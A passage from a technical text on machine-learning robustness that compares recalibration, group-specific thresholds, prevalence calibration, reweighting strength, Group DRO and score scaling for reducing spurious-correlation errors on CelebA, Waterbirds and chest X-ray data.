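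Surana's text experiment is consistent with this limit. The best temperature was 1.0 for all three models, so temperature scaling left every ECE unchanged. Surana attributes this to the pattern of errors, which differs between groups under reweighting and does not follow confidence under Group DRO. A coarse search grid could also have returned 1.0 for all three models, so the experiment is weak evidence that temperature scaling has no effect.

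Platt scaling did much better on Liu's tabular data. It lowered the mean ECE after SMOTE from 6.1 to 2.1 points, and isotonic regression lowered it to 2.5. Both values are below the 5.2 points for trees trained without resampling, so recalibration must also have removed calibration error that SMOTE had not caused. The comparison does not include a recalibrated model trained on the original data, which might have done just as well.

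Recalibration lowered both AUC and F1. AUC fell by 0.019 relative to the SMOTE model, partly because recalibration sets aside 30% of the training data. The loss of 0.002 that Liu reports is relative to the trees without resampling. F1 fell from 0.546 to 0.511, below the 0.530 that the trees reached without SMOTE. As with prior correction, keeping a 50% threshold after recalibration undoes the change in decisions that people usually resample to get.

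Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration did not fully correct the overestimated risks caused by resampling. Fitting a curve to the scores can correct their scale, but it cannot restore information the model lost by training on fewer real records.

### Recalibration by group

A single curve for everyone cannot correct errors that differ between groups, such as the unequal shifts that inverse-frequency weights cause for women and men in CelebA. The natural extension fits a separate curve for each value of the attribute $g$:

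$$p=\sigma(a_g z+b_g)$$

This requires enough held-out images in each group and knowledge of every new image's attribute. CelebA's standard validation set has 182 blond men, and most of the information they provide about the offset for men comes from the few whose hair colour is hard to judge.

Even a perfect fit does not equalise error rates. As long as $a_g$ is positive, the curve preserves the order of the images within a group, so recalibration changes only which of the same combinations of missed cases and false alarms a 50% threshold selects. A group-balanced CelebA model then misses many of the blond men it identified before recalibration, so the gap in missed cases grows even as calibration within each sex improves. Keeping the earlier decisions requires a separate, lower threshold for each sex.

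Choosing thresholds by group does not reliably equalise errors either. Surana searched for a threshold for each identity that would bring its error rate closest to that of comments without an identity. The table gives the difference between the two error rates for the ERM model on test data.

| Identity mentioned | One threshold | Own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| white | 19.9 points | 19.7 points |
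| Muslim | 9.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Christian | 3.8 points | 3.0 points |
| female | 3.6 points | 4.7 points |
| male | 5.1 points | 4.7 points |

The thresholds came from small validation groups, which may explain why two of the gaps grew. The gap for comments that mention white people arises because the model ranks toxic and harmless comments within that group poorly, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.94 overall. Applying a threshold or a rising curve to its scores cannot improve that ranking.

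### Calibrating every group to the same prevalence

Ordinary recalibration by group matches predictions to each group's real prevalence, including any part of it that comes from a spurious correlation. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, instead calibrate every group to the same prevalence. They study pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, so a model can use the drain as a sign of the disease, but this doesn't help with patients who have not yet been treated.

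Let $\pi_g$ be the prevalence in a group and $\pi^*$ the common target. In terms of odds, the corrected risk $r'$ follows from the predicted risk $r$ by

$$\text{odds}(r')=\text{odds}(r)\cdot\frac{\text{odds}(\pi^*)}{\text{odds}(\pi_g)},\qquad \text{odds}(u)=\frac{u}{1-u}$$

This is the same prior correction with a different target prevalence, $\pi^*$. In the training data, 75% of patients with pneumothorax have a drain and 75% of patients without pneumothorax do not. If the two classes are equal in size, the prevalence of pneumothorax is 75% among patients with a drain and 25% among those without. Setting $\pi^*=50\%$ divides the odds by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for the others. A 75% risk with a drain and a 25% risk without one both become 50%, because in each case the X-ray adds no information beyond whether there is a drain.

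The researchers fit a flexible curve to each group's validation images, weighting the classes equally, so the model need not be calibrated beforehand. They evaluate the result by AUC on two halves of a balanced test set. In the aligned half, patients with pneumothorax have a drain and the others do not, while the misaligned half reverses this. Recalibrating a group cannot change the order of patients within it, but it can change their order relative to patients in the other group. This can affect the AUC in both halves because each compares patients with a drain to patients without one.

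| Model trained by ERM | Aligned AUC, before and after | Misaligned AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.50 → 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, fixed features, CheXpert | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, fixed features, CheXpert | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.89 |

On the misaligned half, the first DenseNet ranked a healthy patient with a drain above an ill patient without one 77% of the time. After recalibration, it ranked the ill patient higher 73% of the time, although the network itself had not changed. Last-layer retraining reached only 45% on this measure, or 59% with recalibration. The network had evidently learned the signs of the disease as well as the drain, which agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that ERM features often contain the information a robust classifier needs.

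Kina and Petersen also tried to equalise the groups during training by penalising differences between the two groups' average scores within each class. This gave the best combined result with MedImageInsight, an AUC of 0.77 on the aligned half and 0.89 on the misaligned half. Recalibrating afterwards made that model slightly worse, and the researchers don't explain why.

Each half of the test set has only 50 images, so an AUC of 0.73 has a margin of error of about 0.14, which repeating the training ten times does not reduce. The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is far larger than this margin, but many of the differences between methods are not. With both medical foundation models, the misaligned half ended up with a much higher AUC than the aligned half, so the correction seems to have overshot. The method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. The study does not report ECE.

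The fall on the aligned half occurs because equalised probabilities leave out evidence that is valid in the training population. If 75% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, an equalised probability of 50% is 25 points too low for them. Equalised probabilities are calibrated for a hypothetical population in which drains and disease are unrelated. They suit finding untreated disease, where the drain should not count. For estimating an actual patient's risk, the same formula converts them back, with the prevalence in that patient's group as the target.

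## Choosing how strongly to mitigate

Most of the experiments so far compare ordinary training with full balance. A developer can also mitigate less or more strongly than that, and the choice affects accuracy, bias and calibration.

### One exponent for strength

Suppose each image's weight is proportional to the size of its group raised to the power $-\alpha$. Scaled so that the weights average one, this gives

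$$w_g=\frac{n\,n_g^{-\alpha}}{\sum_h n_h^{1-\alpha}},\qquad \text{new share of group } g=\frac{n_g^{1-\alpha}}{\sum_h n_h^{1-\alpha}}$$

An exponent of 0 gives ERM, 0.5 gives square-root weighting, and 1 gives inverse-frequency weighting, where every group has the same share of the total weight. Above 1, the rarest group has the largest share.

| Group | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=1.2$ | $\alpha=1.8$ |
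|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, non-blond woman | 44.0% | 37.4% | 25% | 18.3% | 3.6% |
| CelebA, non-blond man | 41.1% | 36.2% | 25% | 18.5% | 3.8% |
| CelebA, blond woman | 14.1% | 21.2% | 25% | 23.0% | 8.9% |
| CelebA, blond man | 0.9% | 5.2% | 25% | 40.2% | 83.8% |
| Waterbirds, landbird on land | 73.0% | 52.5% | 25% | 15.7% | 2.4% |
| Waterbirds, landbird on water | 3.8% | 12.0% | 25% | 28.3% | 25.4% |
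| Waterbirds, waterbird on land | 1.2% | 6.6% | 25% | 36.0% | 65.9% |
| Waterbirds, waterbird on water | 22.0% | 28.8% | 25% | 20.0% | 6.3% |

Partial balance weakens the spurious correlation without removing it. With an exponent of 0.5, 81% of the birds in each Waterbirds class are still on the matching background, down from 95%. An exponent above 1 reverses the correlation, and at 1.8 about 91% of the birds in each class are on the non-matching background.

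The exponent also determines how far predicted probabilities shift. Full inverse-frequency weighting multiplies a man's predicted odds of "blond" by 48, so an exponent of $\alpha$ multiplies them by $48^{\alpha}$, which is 6.9 at half strength ($\alpha = 0.5$). A man with a true probability of 5% then gets a prediction of 27%, compared with 72% at full strength. At half strength, a 50% threshold corresponds to a true probability of 13% for men and 36% for women, compared with 2% and 24% at full strength.

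These figures apply only if the weights keep their effect. In a network that fits every training image, an exponent of 1 may do no more than an exponent of 0, so the strength of mitigation also depends on the length of training and the penalty on large parameters.

### Square-root weighting as a midpoint

Yang and colleagues included square-root weighting in their benchmark. The table compares it with ERM and full reweighting when group labels are known.

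| | CelebA, 0 | CelebA, 0.5 | CelebA, 1 | Waterbirds, 0 | Waterbirds, 0.5 | Waterbirds, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95.1% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 84.1% | 88.7% | 91.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 62.6% | 82.4% | 89.7% | 69.1% | 78.6% | 86.9% |
| Worst-class precision | 76.4% | 69.0% | 63.2% | 60.7% | 69.6% | 77.5% |
| ECE | 3.3 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 12.9 | 8.2 | 7.0 |

Square-root weighting falls in the middle on every measure for both datasets. Stronger weighting improves performance on the worst group in CelebA but worsens every other measure. On Waterbirds, it improves all four measures, so there is no trade-off within this range.

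On CelebA, moving from ERM to square-root weighting offers a better trade-off than moving from square-root to full weighting. Square-root weighting achieves 73% of full weighting's gain in worst-group accuracy, with 47% of its loss in average accuracy and 54% of its rise in ECE. Compared with ERM, square-root weighting recognises about 36 more of the 180 blond men in the test set and adds about 390 false alarms. Full weighting recognises at least 13 more blond men than square-root weighting and adds about 340 more false alarms. Whether to use full weighting therefore depends on how harmful a false alarm is.

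The benchmark tuned each method separately, so the three points differ in more than the exponent, and a finer sweep might not give a smooth curve.

With class weights instead of group weights, worst-group accuracy averaged over the 12 datasets, including text, was 59.9% for ERM, 64.2% for square-root weighting and 63.6% for full weighting. The difference between the two weightings is too small to rank them, but they differed more on individual datasets. Full weighting was better by 2.7 points on CelebA and 5.2 points on the CheXpert X-rays, while square-root weighting was better by 7.8 points on NICO++, where neither beat ERM.

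### Past full balance

Zhao, He and colleagues varied a sampling exponent from 0.9 to 2.1 in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (June 2026). An exponent of 1 gives their original weighting. Worst-group accuracy peaked near 1.8 on Waterbirds and near 1.2 on CelebA and MetaShift. They attribute the decline at higher values to unstable training and overfitting on the repeated images.

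The best strength on Waterbirds, 1.8, is surprisingly high, since ordinary sampling at that strength would almost completely reverse the correlation. This is probably because they train with Group DRO, which averages the loss over each group's images in a batch before it weights the groups. Sampling more images of waterbirds on land therefore mainly makes that group's average loss less noisy and ensures that few batches lack the group, rather than directly giving the group more weight in the loss.

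Their group labels are also estimates, which a separate model derives from the images. On CelebA, that model assigned only 50.3% of the blond men in the training set to the right group, so the group the sampler treated as rare differed from the real one.

The location of the peaks is also uncertain. On MetaShift, the smallest test group has 65 images, so an accuracy of 82% has a standard error of almost 5 points. The sweep is a reason to test values somewhat above 1, but 1.8 is not a sensible default for plain reweighting.

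### Strength in Just Train Twice and Group DRO

Just Train Twice sets its strength with $\lambda$, the factor by which it repeats misclassified images. A factor of 1 gives ERM. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tune $\lambda$ and the length of the first training run by worst-group error on the validation set. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), which presents a related method, also notes that this length needs tuning.

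The two settings have to be tuned together because the size of the error set $E$ changes what $\lambda$ means. The misclassified images make up a share

$$\frac{\lambda|E|}{\lambda|E|+n-|E|}$$

of the second model's training data. If $E$ contained exactly the 240 minority images in Waterbirds, a factor of 20 would raise their share to 51%, close to balance. After a single pass, ERM misclassifies about 660 images, and the same factor raises the share of those images to 76%.

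Liu and colleagues report that, averaged over two image and two text datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The gain depends heavily on tuning. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the method reached 70.0% worst-group accuracy on CelebA when attribute labels were available for choosing its settings, with a spread of 10.2 points between runs. Without those labels it reached 48.3%, below ERM's 57.6%.

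Group DRO has no setting that turns it into ERM, because it always targets the worst group's loss. Sagawa and colleagues add an adjustment of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, which shifts training further towards small groups. With $C=0$, training pushes the groups' losses towards equality. With $C=4$ on Waterbirds, the loss on landbirds on land can be 0.47 higher than the loss on waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the same $C$ lets the loss on non-blond women be only 0.09 higher than the loss on blond men, because the groups are all larger.

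Values of $C$ and $\lambda$ therefore don't carry over from one dataset to another. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, searched $C$ from 0 to 4 and $\lambda$ over 20, 50 and 100. The exponent $\alpha$ is easier to interpret, because $\alpha = 1$ always means full balance, but using it requires group labels for the training images.

### Changing the strength after training

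All these settings require a new training run for each strength. Seo and Han avoid this by multiplying a finished model's score for each class by a constant $s_c$ before picking the highest:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_c\; s_c\,p_c(x)$$

They try constants from $1.05^{-200}$ to $1.05^{200}$, keep those that give the best result on validation images with group labels, and apply them to the test set. With two classes, choosing these constants is the same as moving the decision threshold. If $k$ is the constant for "blond" divided by the constant for "not blond", the model answers "blond" whenever its probability exceeds $1/(1+k)$. Full class balance on CelebA corresponds to $k=5.7$ and a threshold of 15%.

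For a ResNet-18 trained by ERM, scaling raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 34.5% to 82.8%. The best average accuracy in the same results was 95.8%, but no single setting achieved both. A fuller table in the paper, which gives 82.1% instead of 82.8%, shows how worst-group and average accuracy trade off under each choice. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Training on CelebA | No scaling | Scaled for the worst group | Scaled for the average |
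|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5 / 95.5 | 82.1 / 92.2 | 45.0 / 95.8 |
| Class reweighting | 70.6 / 94.2 | 82.7 / 91.7 | 48.5 / 95.8 |
| Group reweighting | 88.6 / 92.9 | 90.0 / 92.5 | 66.5 / 93.8 |
| Group DRO | 88.4 / 93.2 | 89.7 / 93.7 | 64.9 / 93.9 |

On CelebA, class reweighting appears to have done little more than a different threshold could. After scaling, its results are nearly the same as ERM's, and Seo and Han describe it as one point on ERM's trade-off curve. Just Train Twice also ends up with the same worst-group accuracy as ERM, 82.9%. Training with group labels reaches a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, although its best average accuracy is 2 points lower than ERM's.

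Much of that remaining advantage comes from the labels and doesn't require retraining the classifier. Seo and Han trained a separate network to recognise sex and then scaled the ERM model's scores differently for men and women. Worst-group accuracy rose to 88.5%, the same as Group DRO without scaling. Labelling the sex of 0.1% of the training images was enough to reach 88.4%. This fits the odds formula, under which group balancing is equivalent to using a separate threshold for each sex.

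A single threshold helps much less on Waterbirds, where it raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 76.3% to 81.6%. Lowering the threshold for "waterbird" correctly classifies more waterbirds on land but also misclassifies more landbirds on water. Choosing the constants separately for each background raised worst-group accuracy to 89.3%. Sorting images into 20 clusters by their features and choosing constants for each cluster gave the same result without an attribute estimate, but lowered average accuracy, weighted by training proportions, from 97.2% to 94.1%.

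Scaling cannot add information that the model lacks. On satellite photographs of 62 kinds of land use, it raised ERM's worst-group accuracy only from 34.5% to 35.7%, and Group DRO did no better, at 33.7%. Scaling also needs some labelled minority images. When it used only 1% of CelebA's validation set, which would contain about two blond men, worst-group accuracy still averaged 79.2% but varied by 10 points between runs.

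Seo and Han did not measure calibration, but if the constants affect only the decision, the original probabilities stay as well calibrated as they were. A photograph with a 20% probability of "blond" can then get the label "blond", but the system should still report 20%. If the system instead normalizes the scaled scores to add up to one and reports them as probabilities, that 20% becomes 59% at $k=5.7$, the same distortion that class weights produce.

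### How close to balance is close enough?

Full balance may be unnecessary even when it is possible. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, published in November 2026, calculated how a linear classifier would perform after training on many different mixes of four groups. In their model, one feature indicates the class and another indicates the attribute, and both follow bell curves. With $y$ and $a$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, the accuracy in a group is

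$$\text{acc}_{y,a}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1+\tau\,y\,a\,m_2+y\,b}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2m_2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The parameter $m_1$ measures how clearly the features separate the two classes, and $m_2$ measures how clearly they separate the two attribute values. The training mix determines $\tau$, how much the classifier relies on the attribute, and $b$, how much it favours one class. When the mix is fully balanced, both $\tau$ and $b$ are zero, and setting $m_1=m_2=2$ gives every group an accuracy of $\Phi(\sqrt{2})$, or 0.921.

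The researchers calculated adjusted accuracy for $49^3$, or about 118,000, mixes. The best tenth all scored at least 0.918, within 0.003 of the score at full balance, and many of these mixes were clearly unbalanced. The unbalanced mixes score well because a slight reliance on the attribute helps the groups that fit the correlation almost as much as it hurts the others, so the mean hardly changes.

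Accuracy in the worst group changes more than the mean does. If 64% of each class fits the correlation, the equations give $\tau=0.1$ and an adjusted accuracy of 0.918, but accuracy in the groups that go against the correlation is 0.897. A mix with about the same mean accuracy as full balance can therefore be 2.4 points less accurate for the minority groups.

Pan and colleagues also trained networks on 343 mixes for each of four datasets, three of images and one of text. Many unbalanced mixes matched or beat the balanced one. Some should do so by luck, since the best of 343 noisy results will usually exceed any particular result. But the broad region of good mixes resembles the one in the theory.

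In another test, on a synthetic version of Waterbirds, oversampling to an unbalanced target chosen by the paper's method gave a worst-group accuracy of 54.1%, compared with 36.6% for oversampling to full balance. For undersampling, the figures were 84.8% and 83.7%. The paper lists an adjusted accuracy of 77.7% for the balanced undersampling run. This must be an error, because adjusted accuracy is a mean over groups and cannot be lower than the worst group's 83.7%.

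Partial rebalancing is most useful when developers have to collect or label minority images. Reducing a severe imbalance to a moderate one may achieve most of the gain, and developers can check whether worst-group accuracy is still rising before paying for more images.

### How the selection rule sets the strength

The choice of exponent can depend on the score used to make it. Among the three strengths in the CelebA table, ERM has the best average accuracy, precision and ECE. Worst-class accuracy, the lower of the accuracies on blond and non-blond people, is about 91.0% with ERM, 93.5% with square-root weighting and 91.5% with full weighting. Worst-group accuracy is highest with full weighting. On Waterbirds, full weighting is best on all of these scores.

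Yang and colleagues compared stopping rules, and stopping at the lowest ECE did worst. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to the best possible stopping point.

| Rule for stopping | Mean of 12 datasets | CelebA | Waterbirds | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Highest balanced accuracy (mean over classes) | 3.4 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
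| Highest overall accuracy | 10.2 | 18.6 | 7.2 | 30.9 |
| Lowest ECE | 17.9 | 20.5 | 11.0 | 20.3 |

Selecting models by overall accuracy does the most harm on CheXpert, where one class makes up 90% of the data and a model can score well while performing poorly on the other. Selecting by worst-class accuracy rules out such models without requiring attribute labels. It does not detect every failure, because a model can recognise most blond people and still miss most blond men.

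The study did not test choosing an exponent, so the losses might differ there. The direction should be similar on data like CelebA, where overall accuracy and ECE get worse as mitigation gets stronger, so choosing by either metric would tend to select no mitigation.

### Tracing the curve and choosing a point

A developer who needs all three quantities can measure them at several strengths and choose afterwards. The following procedure combines the results above:

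1. Estimate the group shares where the model will be used, and set minimum requirements before seeing any results. These might be an average accuracy, an accuracy for every group and a limit on false alarms.
2. Divide the held-out images into three parts, for correcting probabilities, for choosing a model and for the final test. Each part needs enough images from the smallest group.
3. Train one ERM model and vary its decision threshold, first for everyone and then separately for each attribute value if the attribute is known or predictable. This traces a whole curve at almost no cost and shows what retraining has to beat.
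4. Train models with exponents of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25, using several random seeds. Tune the learning rate, penalty and stopping point for each, choosing by worst-group accuracy, or by worst-class accuracy if there are no group labels. Vary the threshold of these models too.
5. Measure ECE before and after correcting the probabilities, both overall and within each group, with the images weighted to match the shares from step 1. Keep the decision thresholds separate, so that correcting the probabilities does not undo the change in decisions.
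6. Plot worst-group accuracy against average accuracy and mark each point with its corrected ECE. Discard any point that another one beats on all three.
7. Among the points that meet the requirements, take the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. If several are within the margin of error, take the one with the lowest ECE or, failing a clear difference there, the weakest correction. Then run the final test once.

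Without the correction in step 5, the calibration measure would penalise stronger mitigation on data like CelebA simply because a higher exponent shifts the odds further.

In Seo and Han's CelebA results, the best method depends on the minimum average accuracy required. If the minimum is 93%, the best choice in their table is scaled Group DRO, which reaches 89.7% accuracy in the worst group. A minimum of 95% rules out every setting of the two methods trained with group labels. The remaining options are ERM or class reweighting with a threshold between the two extremes, which give a worst-group accuracy somewhere between about 45% and 82%.
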